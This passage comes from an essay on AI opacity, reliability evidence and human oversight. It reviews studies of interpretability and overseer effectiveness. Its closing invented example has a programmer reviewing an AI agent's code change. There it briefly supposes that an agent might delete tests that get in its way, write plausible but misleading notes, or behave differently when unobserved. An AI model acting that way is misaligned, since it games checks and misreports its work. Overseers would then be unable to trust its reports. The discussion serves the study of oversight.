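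According to Koskinen, this arrangement breaks down when an AI system is essentially opaque. No accountable person fully grasps how the system works, so nobody can take informed responsibility for it or for the value judgements that may be built into it, such as which kind of mistake is worse. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible.

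Reliabilists could reply that the people who test a system are accountable. A hospital can blame a laboratory for faking or botching its tests, even if nobody there can explain the network. This answers part of the objection, and Koskinen's demand that somebody *fully* grasp the instrument may be too strict. But testers are accountable only for what they tested. If the network fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the hospital may find no one who was careless or who can explain the failure.

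Koskinen also considers treating a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. Some philosophers who accept extended agents require the human to be able to monitor the instrument, which is impossible if the instrument is essentially opaque. Without that requirement, the scientist would be responsible for something they can't examine.

### Using an opaque system to get ideas

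Duede thinks opacity matters much less when scientists use a network to find ideas than when they present its output as a finding. Philosophers call these the contexts of discovery and justification. A chemist may get an idea for a molecule from a dream, and nobody has to show that dreams are reliable if an experiment confirms the idea.

In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably a connection. They then measured which geometric properties affected the predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the result. The proof doesn't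 mention the network, and would be valid even if the network's accuracy had been due to luck.

Duede's other case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. On the measure that Wu and Zhang used, where 0.5 is no better than chance, an existing theory scored 0.583 and a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities missing from the theory explained nearly all the variation in those predictions. They could then justify an improved theory on its own merits.

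These cases show that scientists can learn from a network without understanding it. They have little bearing on a bank or a court, where people often base a decision directly on the output and nobody later replaces that output with a proof. Duede is also less optimistic than Durán about such uses, arguing that success on test data usually falls short of the standards of justification in most scientific disciplines.

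### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence people need also depends on what happens if they are wrong. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles in photographs. The other supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from their faces, and its developers used it to support a theory about the influence of hormones before birth.

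Sullivan argues that the important difference lies outside the networks. Doctors have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, whereas the link between face shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and treats it as an external problem of opacity that people can reduce without looking inside the model. The face network also needs stronger evidence because its mistakes could do more damage. People have used theories about judging character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world.

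An explanation of a network's output also has to be checked against the network itself. Suppose a doctor concludes that the melanoma network would have called a mole healthy if its edge had been smoother. General medical knowledge can't settle whether this is true, because the network could have learned to associate rulers with melanoma, since dermatologists tend to place them beside suspicious moles. Sullivan holds that the more harm an error could do, the more transparent the network's inferences need to be.

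Outside evidence can make an opaque model much more credible by supporting a general connection, such as the one between a mole's appearance and cancer, but it doesn't show that a particular network uses that connection. Sullivan notes that the melanoma network was accurate only on white skin, although the medical connection isn't limited to white patients.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

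Mathematics provides a clearer test because a computer can establish that a proof is correct even if no person understands it. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that belief in the four-colour theorem rests partly on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Because that premise is about equipment, he concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem the way people know the result of an experiment. His argument is close to computational reliabilism, which came decades later.

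The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed. Mathematicians who remember proving a lemma don't test their memory before using the lemma. They may rely on that memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and their knowledge is still mathematical. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out reasoning that they understood.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Kevin Davey accept Burge's argument but deny that it covers neural networks. They imagine a map-checking network with a faultless record. That record would be a strong reason to believe the network's next answer, but it wouldn't give anyone mathematical knowledge.

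Duede and Davey offer a way to trust an AI system's proof without understanding how the system found it. The system can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program can then check that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Because people understand exactly what the checker does, they can know that the theorem is true even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

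A program can check a formal proof without anyone understanding the system that produced it, because the proof contains everything the checker needs. But no program can check from a loan score alone whether the applicant will fail to repay, so the bank has to rely on the system's track record. Even with a formal proof, people must understand the statement that the computer has proved. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a careless statement about fractions could be true only because of that convention. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, though, and mathematicians can read it.

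AI proofs in 2026 have made the gap between certainty and understanding a practical matter. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI in which they accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields (reproduced in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems about a week earlier.

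The medallists objected mainly to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, rather than to possible errors in the proofs. Their reason, in a passage quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of ...". A solution used to be a good sign that someone had found a new idea. According to the summary in a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the medallists say mathematicians should then give talks about the idea, argue over it and simplify it until students can learn it from a textbook. If AI systems produce answers faster than people can do this, mathematicians may know many more theorems without understanding much more mathematics.

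In the 1970s, philosophers disagreed about what kind of knowledge a computer could provide. The medallists accept that AI can settle a problem, but ask what else mathematicians wanted from the solution. Someone who has only a checked proof is like Beisbart's Susan, who has checked every computation but may not grasp how they fit together. Such a person may be certain of the theorem but unable to say which of its assumptions were essential to the proof, or whether a slightly different theorem would also be true.

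Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. The classification of the finite simple groups, a result in algebra, already fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He expects that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what AI produces. This is reasonable, and knowing that a theorem is true could help them look for a simpler proof with more confidence. But Nguyen's reply assumes that somebody still has to do the interpreting, which is much of what the medallists are asking for.

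### Where evidence of reliability runs out

A system's track record is most useful when people only need to know whether a result is correct, new cases resemble the old ones, and someone can catch mistakes before they do much harm. The search for asteroids meets all three conditions. A hospital could also use an accurate pneumonia network to forecast how many of next month's patients will die under its usual care. But the network's record wouldn't justify sending patients with asthma home, because such patients were getting intensive care when the record was compiled.

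Engineers also can't use a system's track record to work out what to repair, and people can't use it to find out whether a decision about them was well founded. Suppose a bank shows that its system is right about 95 per cent of borrowers. An applicant it refused may be among the other 5 per cent, and neither the applicant nor the bank can tell from that figure.

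## Experiments on whether people understand and correct transparent models

A bank whose system is right about most borrowers might give its loan officers a transparent model, so that they can spot the cases where it is wrong. That works only if the officers can use what the model shows them. Researchers have tested this on crowd workers, students, data scientists and chess grandmasters, and have measured three different outcomes:

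- **Feeling:** the person believes that they understand the system.
- **Prediction:** the person can work out what the system will do in a new case.
- **Error-catching:** the person notices that an output is wrong and corrects it.

People may be able to predict a model's output without being able to catch its errors, and vice versa. A prediction is right if it matches the model's output, whereas catching an error means noticing that the output doesn't match the facts. Suppose an apartment is worth $1 million and a model values it at $1.5 million. A buyer who sees exactly how the model reaches $1.5 million may still believe it and overpay. Another buyer may have no idea how the model works but know the street well enough to ignore the valuation.

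### A clear model of house prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured separately how well people could predict a model's output and how well they caught its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either could see its weights or saw only its answer. All versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour there came from how the researchers presented the model.

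In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to copy it.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same one with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

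| Experiment | People recruited | What was new | Did people correct the clear model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the American average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

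Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the extra numbers may have distracted people from the apartment itself, which fits the effect of the warning. Second, in the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's answer before giving their own. Those with the clear model could guess its inflated price fairly well, and may then have stayed close to that figure. Those with the hidden model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which may have helped them when they gave their own answer.

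The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's price and u₂ is the person's final estimate, the *weight of advice* is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

A person who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, having moved half of the way to the model's price. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. It also did not change significantly when the researchers said that the hidden model's prices came from a human expert.

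The participants were members of the public using one simple model with little at stake, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note the irony that they knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its weights. Transparency therefore helped the researchers, who had time to study the model, find the fault, but it didn't help the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another.

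Explanations have worked better in some other settings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a positive overall effect on people's performance, and experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. One possible reason is that a heatmap directs an inspector to a part of the picture to examine, whereas a list of weights draws attention to the model and away from the apartment.

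### What slows people down

Even a correct set of rules takes effort to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which features of rules make them hard to use. The rules concerned the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept about 370, mostly by excluding those who did badly on practice questions.

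Participants could see the rules while answering three kinds of question. They picked a food or drug that fitted the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted them, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict.

People slowed down most when a rule set introduced new concepts, such as by defining "condition A" as a combination of circumstances and using the term in later lines. Adding several of these concepts increased the time per question by about 20 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for longer rules. Repeating the same terms in more lines made little difference.

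People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the researchers wrote out each combination inside the rules instead of giving it a name, though programmers usually name such combinations to make code readable. This is a small reason for caution about Hewitt and his co-authors' proposal to coin new words for a network's concepts, since readers have to learn a new word before it saves them any effort. The extra time presumably shrinks with practice. A doctor, for example, doesn't have to look up "compromised host".

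None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when they had to say what would happen if a fact were different than when they only had to apply the rules. Answering that kind of question is close to one of the harder abilities on Hills's list, inferring a different outcome from a different explanation.

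The longest rule sets in the experiment on length had ten lines, so we can't infer from the results how people would cope with the thousands of rules in R1. The results are also much more informative about prediction than about catching errors. The rules defined what the aliens liked, so participants could find a recommendation that broke the rules but could not find a false rule.

### Data scientists and the age of 38

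Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied professionals rather than crowd workers. They gave a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year to eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Six used a generalized additive model, the kind with readable curves that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features.

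The researchers had planted six common problems in the materials. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The charts showed a spike at 38, but only four of the eleven participants questioned it. Another participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

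On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Ten of them realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, but they could have known this without looking at a chart.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to call it ready for use. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready.

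The type of explanation made some difference. People with the additive model read the charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. More experienced participants were also less easily misled. However, participants in the survey could not explore the data and faced no consequences for approving a bad model. The results show how readily people accept a plausible chart, but they are weaker evidence of what the same people would do before releasing their own product.

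### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had found a similar overconfidence long before, with much simpler machines. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how each one worked, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it was weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts and procedures. They suggested that the illusion arises partly because people who can see a device's parts think they already know what they could work out by looking at it.

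A chart of a model's features could easily make people think they understand the model better than they do. Michael Chromik and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who had no technical background. After seeing explanations of single predictions, these people thought they understood the model as a whole, but became less sure when the researchers questioned them about it.

An explanation may create this feeling even when nobody can understand it. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed videos of three robots to 96 American students taking an AI course and to 83 people with no background in AI or programming. All three robots made the same moves as they crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the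 robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but the researchers didn't tell the viewers that.

The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many of them took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm and thought they could use them to repair the robot if it failed. The other group preferred the robot that announced its moves on four of the five scales but showed no clear preference on intelligence. Some of them were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them, and one wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

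In this study, a background in AI changed why people trusted the numbers but didn't protect them from misplaced trust. The comparison is imperfect because the people with an AI background were students at one university and the others came from a crowd-work site, though the two groups were similar in age and education.

Overall, viewers preferred the robot that gave reasons. But a separate language system had produced those reasons by imitating how a person might explain the same moves. The robot chose its moves using the numbers, which most viewers couldn't interpret. Ehsan and colleagues asked only for rankings and comments, so we can't tell from their study which explanation would have helped people predict the robot's next move. Their results show that people can prefer an explanation that has little to do with how the decision was made.

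This makes it harder to interpret newer results with language models. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts explaining AI decisions in seven scenarios, with and without a written explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI system by 0.26. Ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and rose most among people who had seen the fewest such charts before.

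Those people may well have learned something, because the charts are hard to read without help. But Truss and colleagues measured only what people said about themselves, and more trust is good when the AI system is right but dangerous when it is wrong. Including some scrambled charts, as Kaur and colleagues did, would show whether the written explanations make people better at recognizing when something is wrong.

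### Learning from machine-made rules

Donald Michie, who described the "human window" in chess programs, proposed a stricter test in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises his three grades of machine learning. A *weak* learner gets better with more data, and a *strong* learner can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would have done by studying the data themselves. Researchers can measure this as

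effect = average score of people taught by the machine − average score of people who studied the examples alone

Both groups take the test on new cases, so memorising the examples or feeling well informed isn't enough. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first positive result in 2018, using inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit logical rules from examples. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people couldn't reliably work out a concept from the examples alone, but could apply the machine's definition of it to new cases.

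The benefit was not reliable. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach university students, school pupils and crowd workers machine-learned rules for noughts and crosses, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands so that people wouldn't recognise it.

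For positions that a player could win in two moves, the program had learned the rule of choosing the move that gives the player two "pairs" and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule works because the opponent can't win on the next move and can block only one of the two pairs. Of 90 crowd workers, 58 had middling scores at the start, and the researchers assigned half of these to study with the rules and half without. The group with the rules did better on the two-move positions (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100). They did no better on positions they could win in one move, where there was little to teach.

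This evidence is modest, because the groups were small and there were several kinds of position. More surprisingly, some explanations did harm. Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. They suggest that people who study a rule too complex to take in perform worse than if they had learned alone, and that a rule doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in three moves shows how complexity grows: the player makes a move that creates exactly one pair, which the opponent must block, and then finds a move that creates two pairs. In the experiments, people taught with rules outside the window did significantly worse than people given no explanation.

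In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that people understood more when they were taught simpler concepts before more complex ones. Some rediscovered a divide-and-conquer strategy, which solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones.

In the 2018 study, people read the machine's logical rules directly, but for the later games and sorting tasks experts had to translate the rules into readable English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, asked whether language models could do this translation instead. The strategy to be taught was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with few tests. If any of eight parts could be faulty, a test that divides them into two groups of four gives one bit of information. A test that singles out one part gives only about 0.54 bits, because it will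 probably leave seven parts that could be faulty. Someone who has learned the strategy well should also be able to use it to find a blockage in water pipes or a number in a sorted list.

Language models used as judges rated the machine-written explanations higher than templates that experts had written for earlier studies. In the trial with people, however, the machine-written explanations gave no advantage over learning alone. Short explanations written by experts helped only the learners who had started with higher scores. Some explanations the judges rated highly were wrong because they ignored how the circuit was connected, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

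The models that wrote these explanations, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, and current ones might teach better. Ai and colleagues also call their results exploratory. But the problem with the judges could persist with newer models, because a high mark for clarity and detail doesn't measure whether anyone learned anything. This problem and the higher ratings that GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations received are reasons to test what readers can do with a machine-written explanation, as well as asking whether they liked it.

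### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The people in these studies were mostly beginners learning something that experts already knew. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues instead looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that even the best human players might not know. AlphaZero is a neural network from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

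The researchers searched the network's internal activity for patterns that accompanied its choice of one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it didn't already show up in the games of strong human players. For each pattern they kept, they collected positions in which it was important.

Four grandmasters first solved some chess positions on their own. They then studied similar positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the beginning.

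The experiment was very small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions in the last round. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a form of prediction. AlphaZero plays so much better than people that agreeing with it is usually an improvement, but the grandmasters had no opportunity to catch its mistakes.

Still, the result is encouraging compared with 1977, when Ken Thompson's chess table baffled two International Masters. The table gave them one perfect move at a time, whereas the grandmasters saw groups of positions chosen to illustrate a single idea. Nobody had to put the idea into words. This fits Michie's test well, because the test measures only whether people improve, but a player who learns an idea this way may not be able to explain it to anyone else.

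### Overseers at work

Few of these participants had the job of overseeing a system, but two recent studies come closer to testing oversight. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each situation had six possible responses. An AI assistant removed those it classified as unsafe, leaving people with six, four, two or one to choose from.

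People with only one option made the fastest and most accurate decisions, but they felt less knowledgeable and less responsible for a crash. Kaur's data scientists, by contrast, felt that they understood the charts but missed most of the problems. People needed very little understanding to be accurate in this experiment, because the assistant never ruled out the right response in the nine situations that counted towards the score. The experiment therefore can't show whether overseers would notice a bad recommendation. In the tenth situation every option led to a crash, so noticing wouldn't have helped.

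The other study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), used specialists and a real language model. Small groups of computer scientists and psychologists were asked to check how OpenAI's o4-mini had marked student tests in their own subjects. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each.

Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches that let them concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they had learned that the AI was weak. They also asked to know more about what the AI could do and how it reached its marks. Faas and colleagues collected opinions and designs but didn't compare how many errors each approach caught, so checking every answer may have been the most reliable method. Marking every answer again requires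 no understanding of the model, but takes about as long as marking the tests without it.

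## What an overseer must be able to understand

An overseer who has time to check only a few of an AI system's outputs must know which ones to check. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask more generally what an overseer needs, starting from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

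Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives nobody causal power.
- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day may find the work so dull that they can't keep their mind on it.
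- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to overrule high rankings of applicants of colour.

In this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So if a company names an employee as overseer without providing the necessary information, it can't fairly blame that employee when something goes wrong.

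Epistemic access may require the overseer to know what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, how to influence it, what each intervention would lead to, and which result would be best. Some risks also require knowledge of social or moral norms. The overseer's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but Sterz and colleagues require that it be enough for the overseer's objectives.

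The word "sufficient" is deliberately vague, because a factory robot and an admissions program require different knowledge. This is sensible, but a hospital can't work out from the definition alone what to teach its staff. Epistemic access can also fall well short of intellectual oversight. A worker who knows that a robot arm is about to hit someone, and that the red button stops it safely, may know enough to prevent the injury without knowing why the arm moved.

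### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. It treats monitoring as a *signal detection* task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among many irrelevant signals. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information must be available in time, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly.

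A hospital might use an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. If nobody records which scanner produced each image, staff can't trace mistakes to a new scanner. If the scanner's name appears in tiny print on a crowded screen, the radiologist may not notice it. Even a radiologist who notices it may not realise that the tool has never been tested on scans from that machine.

Signal detection theory also separates an overseer's ability from their willingness to raise an alarm. Let H be the proportion of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and F the proportion of correct outputs that they flag by mistake. On the theory's usual assumptions, the overseer's ability to tell the two apart is

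d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong:

| Overseer | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 of 20 (80%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 2.1 |
| Told to be more suspicious | 18 of 20 (90%) | 196 of 980 (20%) | 2.1 |
| Better informed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 2.6 |

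The suspicious overseer catches two more errors but raises 98 more false alarms, and is no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, an overseer needs better information or a better understanding of it. A warning about relying too much on AI probably works more like an instruction to be suspicious than like better information, unless it also explains where the system tends to fail.

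The theory assumes that each output is either a problem or not. That works for a missed haemorrhage, but two careful overseers may disagree about whether rejecting a job application was unfair. Gaube and colleagues recommend setting clear standards for what counts as problematic behaviour, which means somebody has to settle such questions before monitoring starts.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti has a more demanding idea of control. His *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* adapts two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 in the debate about autonomous weapons. In Ratti's version, scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets both:

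- *Tracking.* The method responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
- *Tracing.* At least one scientist can explain, in terms the field accepts, how the method produced its result.

Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists can check each step against current standards (tracking) and explain how the steps led to the result (tracing). With a network that looks for cancer in medical images, tracking fails if researchers can't tell whether it is responding to the tumour or, like the horse classifier, to something irrelevant in the picture. Tracing fails when an attacker changes the network's answer by altering a few pixels and nobody can work out how the alteration had that effect.

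The worker at the red button could meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions without being able to trace anything. Ratti's conditions are therefore closer to intellectual oversight, while Sterz and colleagues describe what a person needs to prevent harm. Ratti also points out that control doesn't guarantee success, since scientists may be able to follow a method perfectly and discover that it is bad.

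Outside tests, such as removing the watermark from the horse pictures, can provide some evidence of tracking. Tracing requires an account of how the result came about, which a good test record doesn't provide.

### What each task requires

An overseer usually has several tasks, and each requires different knowledge. For some tasks, evidence that the system is reliable can take the place of understanding it.

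| Task | The least a person must know | Can evidence of reliability replace this? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | What a correct output would be in this case | No, but it can show where to look |
| Predicting behaviour in new cases | What the system responds to | Yes, if the new cases resemble the tested ones |
| Judging whether the reasons are good | What determined the output, and what should have | No |
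| Contesting a decision | Which facts led to the decision, and what would change it | No |
| Intervening without doing harm | What each possible action would do now | Yes, if people have tested the action itself |

An overseer can notice a system's error without knowing how the system works if they have separate evidence about the answer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a security program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who watches the video can see that the person has no weapon, without knowing anything about neural networks. A loan officer has much less evidence, because nobody can look at an applicant and see whether they will repay. The officer can notice that a score is unreasonable given the applicant's records, but can't know yet that it is wrong.

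An overseer who knows that a system fails 2 per cent of the time still doesn't know which 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, but other evidence of reliability can narrow the search. In a method that Sterz and colleagues describe, a program gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the program's decision stands. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate. But people never see the cases in which the set has a single answer and it is wrong.

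*Predicting behaviour.* Wood and Rebera then put the same program into an autonomous weapon that operates out of radio range. Nobody can watch the video and correct a mistake, so the commander must know before launch what might cause one. In general, the less people can intervene later, the more they need to predict. A test record may be enough if the weapon will meet only the kinds of people, clothing and weather that its developers tested. To know whether an untested difference matters, the commander needs some idea of what the program responds to.

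An overseer must be able to judge a system's reasons as well as its answers. An admissions program might rank a strong applicant highly because of her school's postcode. The ranking would be right, and a record of right rankings would look good, but an overseer would still have grounds to object. The overseer has to know that the postcode determined the ranking, and why it is a bad basis for choosing students.

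Sometimes the system doesn't account for the important reason at all. Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss a morally important reason not to attack. An officer could recognise this reason without knowing how the system works, but would have to know that the system doesn't take it into account. Otherwise the officer might assume that it does.

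*Contesting a decision.* Usually someone affected by a decision contests it, and the overseer has to deal with the complaint. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without some insight into why they were made. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records show two missed payments. An applicant who learns this can prove that the payments belonged to someone with the same name, but she couldn't identify the error if the bank told her only that its system is usually right.

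An overseer has to know what will happen after a system stops, because stopping it isn't always safe. Switching off a drone's motors in the air makes it fall, and someone who depends on an automatic insulin pump may become ill if a nurse stops it and doesn't replace the insulin. A factory worker can rely on a robot's stop button without understanding how it works if engineers have tested it under similar conditions. But evidence that the robot normally works well doesn't show that it stops safely.

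### An invented example: approving a change by an AI agent

An imaginary programmer called Mira maintains the booking program for a group of clinics and decides which changes go into it. Patients pay by card when they book, and the program gives up if the payment company's server doesn't reply within two seconds. Patients have complained about failed payments. An AI agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself, proposes a twelve-line change. With this change, the program would try again up to three times if the server didn't reply. In its note, the agent attributes the failures to brief network faults. The change passes all the program's tests.

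Mira first has to understand what the program will do differently. She thinks of a case in which the server takes the money but its reply gets lost, so the program asks for the money again. This is harmless if each attempt carries the same reference number, because the server can recognise the repeat. But Mira reads the code and sees that it creates a new number for every attempt, so a patient could pay four times for one appointment. The tests missed this because the imitation server they use never loses a reply after taking a payment.

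Mira finds the mistake without knowing anything about the agent. The agent may be a neural network with a trillion weights, but its change is twelve lines of ordinary code, which she can understand as well as if a colleague had written them. She also needs to know how the payment server works, which the twelve lines don't show.

An overseer must understand the reason for a change. Even if the agent corrects the reference numbers, Mira still has to decide whether trying again is a good solution. The program's log shows that nearly all the failures happen at nine on Monday mornings, when the week's appointments become available, so the cause is probably an overloaded server rather than network faults. If 300 patients a minute try to pay and the program makes four attempts for each, the server could receive 1,200 requests a minute and become even slower. The code would then do what the agent's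 note describes, but the note is wrong about the problem.

The reason that would justify a change may differ from what led the agent to propose it. The agent may have tried several changes, kept the first that passed the tests, and then written a plausible note. Mira can reject the change from the log alone, without knowing whether this happened. If the log had shown brief network faults, the change would have been reasonable however the agent arrived at it.

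**The agent's general dispositions.** How the agent arrived at the change matters for what Mira should expect next time. An agent that aims only to pass tests may delete a test that gets in its way. Mira might want to know how often the agent deletes tests for this reason, whether it edits files unrelated to its task, and whether it reports when it is unsure. She can learn very little about any of these from one change.

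Evidence of reliability is more useful here than for judging the change itself. If Mira has carefully checked 200 of the agent's changes and found that 6 did something its notes didn't mention, she can estimate that this happens in roughly 3 per cent of similar changes. The estimate may not hold for a new version of the agent, for a much harder task, or if the agent behaves differently when it expects nobody to check.

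When a change is only twelve lines long, Mira hardly needs to know about the agent's dispositions. She can accept a good change from a stranger or from an agent she distrusts. But if the agent rewrites 40,000 lines and she can read 400 lines an hour, checking them all would take 100 hours. She would have to choose which parts to read and rely on tests and her knowledge of the agent for the rest. A maintainer who can understand less of a change has to rely more on evidence about whatever produced it.

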